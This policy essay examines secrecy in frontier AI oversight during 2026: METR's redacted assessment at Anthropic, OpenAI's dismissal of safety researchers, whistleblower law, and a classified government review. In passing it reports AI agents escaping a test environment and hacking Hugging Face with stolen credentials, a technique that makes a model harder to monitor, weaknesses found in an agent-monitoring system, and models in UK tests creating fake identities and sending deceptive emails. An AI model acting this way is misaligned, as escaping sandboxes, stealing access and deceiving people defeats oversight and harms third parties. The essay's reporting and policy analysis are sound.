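In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners could repair their products before attackers had anything comparable. This is among the strongest arguments for restricted access, and the secrecy was limited, since the public knew that the model existed and roughly what it could do. But Anthropic chose the partners, so software firms it left out had to wait, and most independent researchers couldn't check the company's claims about the model.

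Developers also use models internally before they announce them, which can hide how fast AI is progressing. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) gives an example from Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The company's internal models show that progress did not just jump once, with Mythos, and otherwise continue at its old pace, as someone looking only at its public models could argue.

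### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data.

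Few outsiders have seen as much of a competitive company's research as Anthropic showed METR. The evaluators had data on the main stages of training and the computing power each used, test scores for internal models, the company's analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests into one scale:

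| Measurement | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate has doubled, AI would have added about 0.8 times the earlier rate and everything else about 0.2 times.

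These public numbers fit a doubling, but they would also fit a much smaller change. METR's confidence came largely from evidence it couldn't publish.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say whether the company had used that right and whether any finding depended on what it removed, and the report opens with such a statement. METR shared its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

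Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a plausible safety reason, because a competitor that learned which research methods were working could copy them and speed up the race. A company would also want the same redactions for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have removed for safety alone.

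One missing part was the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research down again, such as a shortage of computing power. Mowshowitz regretted losing it but thought the report was worth having without it. That seems right in this case, but the analysis would have been among the most useful parts for a legislator because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

METR's earlier work with AI companies involved fewer deletions, or at least less important ones. In October 2025 Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026 METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from the exceptions it notes,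 the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic became more secretive during 2026. The autumn study was about how the company does research, which is what competitors most want to know. Even so, if the greatest danger lies in AI research, evaluators will keep facing the same problem.

### The August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research. In an August 2026 risk report that covered this subject, the company said Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its main codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company also said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

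METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

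Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, so it is hard to call false. But a reader would probably have imagined a number like 1.4, and would not have known that the company considered the threshold within reach. Measurements of this kind are far too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

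On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. How much METR influenced the decision is unclear.

### An evaluator who can't show the evidence

METR was in a much stronger position than Jay Rockefeller, who couldn't consult staff or a lawyer about Stellar Wind. METR had technical staff, eleven weeks and internal data, and it could publicly contradict the company it was studying. The material also seems to have changed minds at METR. Mowshowitz says the team hadn't expected much acceleration, and a finding is more believable when the evaluator didn't expect it.

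Readers have to trust METR's judgment. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine them. Another team might have settled on 1.4 from the same data, but it would need Anthropic's permission to see them. In February, Anthropic's case also relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says it didn't consider whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

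An evaluator that depends on companies for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, as members of the Gang of Eight do with the intelligence agencies. METR's criticism of the August report suggests METR can resist this pressure, at least when the disagreement is fairly mild. Lawmakers could reduce the pressure by requiring companies to give evaluators access, as Amodei and others have proposed.

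METR's right to say that important evidence was missing may have been the most valuable term in the agreement. It turned what could have been a deep secret into a shallow one, meaning that outsiders know the secret exists but not what it contains. Members of Congress now know that there is something specific to ask for. Mowshowitz, for example, endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that they subpoena Anthropic.

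Giving evaluators access carries some risk of theft. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they got nothing sensitive. But when hundreds of employees already know the material, a few evaluators add little to the risk of a leak, just as a few more lawyers would have added little to that risk for Stellar Wind. A company can therefore show outsiders far more than it would let them publish.

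### OpenAI's dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

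The two sides agree on very little:

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it happen? | A pattern of misconduct that broke clear policies on information | Balesni believes the company put its near-term interests ahead of safety |
| Did it concern METR? | It has not linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident | Korbak says managers told him, orally, that it was about how he communicated with METR |
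| Were the rules clear? | Yes | No, because OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation as it went along |
| Did it concern speaking out? | No | Whatever the reason, the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak |

Wang's case seems to have little to do with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Wang wrote on social media that OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, says she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. According to the letter, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

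The letter also denies that any of the three was behind a September article in *The Information*, a technology news site, about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. Balesni had been discussing limits on such techniques with people at other organizations. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about these discussions, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

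Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have told METR something that OpenAI's rules didn't allow, sincerely believing his job required it. OpenAI could then say it punished a breach of confidentiality, and he could say he lost his job for helping an outside investigation. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company gave no more specific reason but said it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust." Employers often keep quiet about dismissals for legal reasons, so the silence isn't strong evidence against OpenAI. But because of it, outsiders can't tell which rule the researchers broke, and their former colleagues may not know either.

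Employees who are unsure what they may share with outside evaluators will probably share less than the rules allow. That could weaken METR's work even if OpenAI never restricted METR's access, because evaluators learn a lot from people who volunteer that a chart is misleading or that a test was repeated until it passed. The three researchers asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

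They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. This hadn't happened by October 22, when METR published an account of a three-week exercise. In that exercise, one METR staff member and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

In 2024, OpenAI had already fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He went on to argue for much tighter secrecy, which is a little surprising, but he wanted to protect methods and weights, and presumably didn't think his document contained either.

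### What the law protects

In 2024 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary American whistleblower laws, which protect employees who report lawbreaking, didn't help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

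California partly filled this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who report a developer's activities because they reasonably believe those activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

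The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A safety evaluator who thought a company's public risk report was seriously misleading could take it to the attorney general, since the law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who noticed the same thing while training the model might not be protected under this law, and a contractor would not be.

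SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper or to a private evaluator such as METR, which are among the places they would most want to go. So this part of the law probably wouldn't have helped Korbak even if his account is entirely correct, and in any case he has described his conversations with METR as ordinary work.

Companies also don't have to report everything that sounds alarming. The law didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it injures or kills someone.

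Retaliation is difficult to prove under any law. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to strengthen the pending federal proposals, but courts would still have to decide which explanation for a dismissal was true.

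### Companies and classified programs

AI companies have weaker tools for keeping secrets than a government has, but they also have fewer duties to share them:

| | Classified program | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for telling outsiders | Possibly prison | Usually dismissal or a lawsuit, and perhaps the loss of shares |
| Quitting | Employees can leave but must keep the secrets | Employees can leave for a competitor and take what they remember |
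| Money | Congress provides it, sometimes without knowing what it is for | Investors and customers provide it and can stop |
| Experts outside | Only those whom officials read in | Competitors already understand much of the technology |
| Duty to tell legislators | Twelve posts, even for a waived Pentagon program | No general duty |

Federal law makes stealing trade secrets a crime, but mainly when someone takes them for another party's economic benefit. It applies more clearly to a spy or a defecting engineer than to an employee who warns a reporter.

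The difference in penalties affects what employees do. In 1945, Leo Szilard had to send his petition through Groves. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed their names to *Pacing the Frontier*, a public petition asking the government to help slow down automated AI development. Executives at other companies could read it the same day.

Investors and competitors are less reliable checks. Investors want to know about threats to the value of their shares, which include only some dangers to the public. Competitors can spot implausible claims, but Anthropic gave fear of competitors as the reason for its redactions. A company with no rivals would have less need for secrecy, but it would also have no competitors who could tell that something was wrong.

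Companies have the most freedom in the last row of the table. An AI developer can, without telling any legislator, begin training a model that may automate most of the developer's own research. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are useful, but the office isn't a legislature and doesn't control the company's money.

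### How many people can steer a model?

Nobody outside the AI companies can give a good estimate of how many people inside them see all the important results. The inspectors general eventually published how many people had access to Stellar Wind, broken down by agency, but no AI company has published anything similar for a model. METR looked at Anthropic's headcount, but only some of the people who work on research see all the important results, and fewer still can stop a training run.

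The other available figures measure control no better. The 394 people who signed the petition had an opinion about AI development, but many may have known little about OpenAI's newest model. METR's count of roughly 15 interviews shows only how many employees it talked to. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety. There is little public evidence of what those groups see before a decision or how often they change one.

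A useful estimate would need the history of at least one model: who saw the full test results before the company began using it internally, who could have delayed it, and what happened when somebody tried. Until a company releases such a history, guesses of 30 people and 1,000 people both fit what is known about OpenAI.

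## Classified US government review of frontier AI, June–December 2026

In June 2026 the US government set out to examine the most capable AI models before their release, using classified tests. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, deals mostly with defending computer networks against hackers, but Section 3 covers new AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

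### What section 3 sets up

The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities," such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model," and to design a voluntary framework for developers. A model would go through these steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
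2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.
3. The government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer gives early access to "trusted partners," which it has selected together with the government.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

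The order puts the 30 days before a model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe the period as coming just before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have a model before the public gets it.

Developers have no right to see how their own models scored, because officials share the assessments only "as appropriate." The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Treasury and Homeland Security departments share the job of developing the tests, but the NSA probably has most of the expertise.

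Participation is voluntary. The order says that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, permit or advance clearance for AI models.

Government testing wasn't very open before June either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let a Commerce Department agency test their major models before and after release. Those agreements didn't provide for publishing the results. But a civilian agency could choose to publish some of its findings, whereas anyone who discloses classified results without permission can go to prison.

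### Two models withdrawn within hours

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in its lawsuit for records about the review. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

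The department used its power over exports, not the new order, and cited a national security concern that it didn't disclose. Five Democratic senators, in a letter that Sen. Mark Warner's office published on August 4, wrote that the concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak," a way to get around a model's safeguards. For two weeks after the department acted, Anthropic negotiated with it in private. On June 26 the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had vetted. The government had requested this without issuing a public order.

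Officials may have had good reason to worry, since a jailbroken model that is very good at hacking could do a lot of damage. But customers who lost access couldn't tell how serious the danger was, and other developers couldn't check their own models for the same weakness unless officials told them about it privately.

These events cast doubt on whether the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favors lighter regulation, also called it a de facto licensing regime. They are probably right about the largest companies, because a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's two best models in an afternoon has a strong reason to take part, whatever the order says about licensing.

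### A framework that companies couldn't copy

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The order classified the tests but not the framework, so many people had expected to read it. An official told Axios that the White House wouldn't necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

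The next day, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies went to the White House to review the document, which contains rules that companies are supposed to follow. Officials wouldn't let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, Axios reported. Members of Congress in the Gang of Eight face a similar limit, since they usually can't take notes at their briefings.

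OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an advantage over the other companies under review because they had already commented on a draft of the rules. According to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the three companies asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Seeing the draft and getting at least one rule changed gave them more control than any member of Congress is known to have had.

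People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to Axios:

- A covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk."
- Open models are excluded, and the framework doesn't restrict them once a developer has released them.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access.
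- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by an unreleased model, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The vague definition matters more because the threshold is secret. One source said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making a new frontier model. That may be true of the three or four leading developers. A smaller company could easily guess wrong, and it couldn't tell whether officials were treating it the same as its larger competitors.

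The review exempts open models, but the NSA can download and test them without asking anyone, which makes the gap smaller. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) points out that the exemption covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Those companies would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review anyway. However, the agency can test open models only after their release, when nobody can take them back.

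The timing of the review seems a bigger weakness. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. By then a developer may have been using the model in its own research for months. If Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months between a new capability and its announcement is about right, the government would see a model only near the end of the period he worried about. Limiting employees' access during the review would briefly restrict internal use, but the company would already have gained most of the benefit from that use.

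### Who knows what

The review has produced several groups with very different knowledge:

| Group | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | The tests, the threshold, the results, and how submitted models behave | Decide which models are covered |
| White House offices and other agencies in the review | The framework, the trusted partners, and probably many of the results | Change the framework and help select partners |
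| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | A draft and the final text, their own models, and any results officials share | Ask for changes, or refuse to take part |
| Other companies at the August meeting | The final text, without a copy | Ask questions, or refuse to take part |
| Trusted partners | The early models they receive | Repair their own software before attackers get similar models |
| Companies left out | Press reports | Guess whether their models would be covered |
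| Congress | The order, press reports, and anything officials have said privately | Ask questions, hold hearings, withhold money or pass a law |
| Allied governments | No details that anyone has made public | Test models themselves, if developers agree |
| The public | The order and press reports | Sue for records |

Nobody has published how many officials have seen the tests or results. In Pozen's terms, the review is a shallow secret because the public knows it exists and roughly what it is for. Outsiders can therefore ask fairly precise questions about it, which few people could do about Stellar Wind before 2005.

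Excluding companies could also weaken the review itself. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry in the industry that firms that weren't briefed may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. The article also says that officials, who wouldn't publish the framework, told companies they were planning a public event in August to promote it.

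Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. An allied government that depends on American models might not learn of a restriction until it lost access, as happened to users around the world on June 12.

### What Congress was told

In their August 4 letter, the senators asked six senior officials for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know what standards the administration used, which laws it relied on, which officials made the decisions, and how a company could appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing.

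One of the five was Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee and a member of the Gang of Eight. If anyone in the Senate minority had received a full private explanation, it would probably have been him. Members sometimes ask in public about things they have heard in private, as Ron Wyden did in 2013, so the letter doesn't prove that Warner knew nothing. But it covers such basic matters, including which agencies were responsible, that he probably hadn't received satisfactory answers.

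Two months later the framework was still secret, and the administration hadn't given the first group the public rules they wanted. Gold (2026) reported on October 6, in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, that two Democratic senators had written to administration officials again, this time about the industry's influence on the framework.

The order gives Congress no right to any of this information. Officials must disclose even a waived special access program to the holders of twelve committee posts, but that requirement would apply only if officials had made the testing a special access program, and there is no public sign that they have. The NSA must keep the intelligence committees informed about its intelligence activities, but officials could argue that testing an American company's product is not an intelligence activity.

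The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, also had to work from the public text. In July it told them that the order didn't define a covered frontier model and left unclear how agencies would pay for some of the new work. It also warned that the review would miss important models if major developers declined to take part. Democrats in Congress can ask about these problems, but letters from the minority party are easy to ignore. Their questions may be harder to ignore from January, because they swept the November midterm elections and committee chairs can issue subpoenas.

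Groups outside Congress have also pressed for publication. On September 9, more than 25 organizations from left and right asked Trump to release the framework, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation as *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they praised the administration's work on AI before asking it to be more open.

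### The testing center stops publishing

The Commerce Department's own AI testing group, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary agreements with developers, tests models before release and works with allied governments. Days after Trump signed the order, news came out that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing reports on its assessments. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, called this censorship.

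The request probably matters more than the secrecy of the new NSA tests. Classifying those tests took nothing from outsiders, who had never seen them. CAISI's reports, by contrast, had given researchers and smaller companies a government opinion of particular models to read and dispute. The administration could have removed the sensitive scores and kept publishing the rest, even if, as it could argue, foreign spies can use detailed scores to identify the models most worth stealing.

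Two later moves also brought AI oversight closer to the White House and the intelligence agencies. In October the Director of National Intelligence took charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's staff were informally answering to a White House office. Such an arrangement leaves CAISI formally within the Commerce Department but makes it harder for a committee that oversees the department to learn who is giving CAISI instructions.

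### The lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the companies involved. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had set up under the same order. Only the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director answered within ten days, and it said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

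Protect Democracy sued on September 1. It argued that the order called for classifying only the tests, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies. It wanted the records by September 30, partly because California's legislature was considering AI standards without having seen the federal rules. On its page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group says that frontier models should have rigorous safety tests, but it objects that the executive branch is choosing who may release a model and who may use it first without any outside check.

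The government sent 132 pages in mid-September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding every page it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's index of the 30 records:

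| Record | Pages | Date | Reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | July 31 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, and protection of internal advice |
| A draft executive order discussing legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Protection of internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies who the trusted partners are | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

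The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so the government now seems to treat at least part of the framework as classified. In August a White House official had implied that it wasn't, and officials had shown it to a room full of company staff. The framework may have a classified part that the companies didn't see, or someone may have classified the document later. Obama's classification order allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. In its letter, the government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. This wording falls between the standards for Secret and Top Secret, so it doesn't settle how sensitive the framework is.

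According to the index, officials also began sending companies the names of partners approved for early access on June 25, five weeks before they finished the framework for choosing them. The only record the government identified on its legal authority is a draft that predates the order. Even the companies under review may not know its legal basis, much as the NSA's lawyers couldn't read the legal opinion that supported Stellar Wind in 2001.

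The government says it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies gave it. Confidentiality is a reasonable concern, and publishing the names could also show hackers who has an unreleased model. But early access is valuable, because a bank that gets a strong model first can find and repair flaws before its competitors do. While the names and the selection criteria are both secret, outsiders can't check for favoritism. Publishing the criteria without the names would let excluded companies see whether they qualified.

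By early November the framework was still unpublished. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce the key documents despite the September agreement. No court is known to have ruled on the administration's reasons for withholding them.

### The case for classified tests

Hickok (2026) criticizes the secret tests in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but grants that classifying them keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A good test of hacking ability might use real flaws in software that people still rely on, and publishing the test would give attackers a list of those flaws.

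Secrecy also keeps the tests useful. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, and if it knew the threshold, it could aim to finish just below it. Companies need some confidentiality too, or they wouldn't hand over their most valuable product. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a target for theft. That risk is a reason to keep the list of reviewers short.

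Hickok objects that the order leaves out nearly every ordinary check. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Smaller companies, journalists and academics can't learn what the threshold is or whether the government applies it consistently. Even many security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure won't know the results, though they must defend against the same capabilities. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and courts can eventually examine the record.

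I think the argument for secrecy holds for the test questions, the exact threshold and some of the results, but it is much weaker for the framework. Attackers would gain very little from reading how a company asks for a review, which officials decide, or how a company can appeal. The order separated the secret tests from the voluntary process, so the White House could have published the process without weakening the tests.

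A recent British example suggests that some results can be public too. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, giving the models internet access and turning off important safeguards. The institute reported that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. The report gave outsiders reason to worry about both models without disclosing the tests themselves.

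### Reviewing a model and directing its development

The Manhattan Project is a poor model for this kind of secrecy because the government doesn't develop the AI models it reviews. Groves chose the sites, hired the contractors and spent public money. AI companies decide what to build, pay for it with private money and employ the people who understand it. Under the order, the NSA gets a nearly finished model for up to 30 days and has no authority to demand changes. Secrecy in the review therefore mainly narrows control over judging and releasing models, while the companies keep control over training them.

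The review could even give the government as a whole more control. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an administration that tests models itself is a better-informed superior, so it depends less on what the companies choose to tell it. This would strengthen a few officials in their dealings with AI companies without giving Congress or the public any more power over those officials. Secrecy had a similar effect after 1946, when it often strengthened presidents against Congress.

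The government may also do more than review models. The senators asked what legal basis officials had for any model changes they had requested from a company, formally or informally, especially under the threat of export controls. The senators evidently thought this had happened or might happen. If officials can privately tell a developer to alter a model or lose the right to sell it, they have some control over its development. Nobody outside would know which changes came from the company and which from the government, or whether a change made the model safer.

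### Outside auditors and new bills

The Super Intelligence Force has until December 31 to hire outside auditors. The auditors could supply some of the independent judgment that the order leaves out, but this depends largely on whom their contracts let them report to. METR's work at Anthropic was useful partly because METR could say publicly that the company had removed important evidence. Auditors who could report only to the officials who hired them would make the review more competent, but no one else could check it. If they could also brief congressional committees and their cleared staff, a few dozen more people could question the results, with little extra risk of a leak.

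Some members of Congress want to move oversight out of the intelligence agencies. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a federal framework for frontier AI under civilian leadership. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, told Fortune that this work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned." Civilian officials would then see what the NSA now sees, and the committees that oversee their agency would have a clearer claim to ask about it.

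A civilian agency isn't necessarily open, though. The administration could ask CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, to stop publishing. For disclosure to continue under a White House that prefers secrecy, a law would have to specify what the agency must release and to whom.

Lawmakers have several other proposals, including the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules on transparency, risk assessment and security testing. Requiring more tests would give officials more information but wouldn't by itself inform Congress or the public.

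Congress could adapt the Atomic Energy Act's duty to inform a joint committee, which covered a subject at least as sensitive as frontier AI. A similar clause for AI would let the NSA keep its tests secret from the public while giving members of both parties the threshold, the results and the list of trusted partners. Those members would still need technical staff to interpret this information, and the right to tell the rest of Congress when something was wrong.
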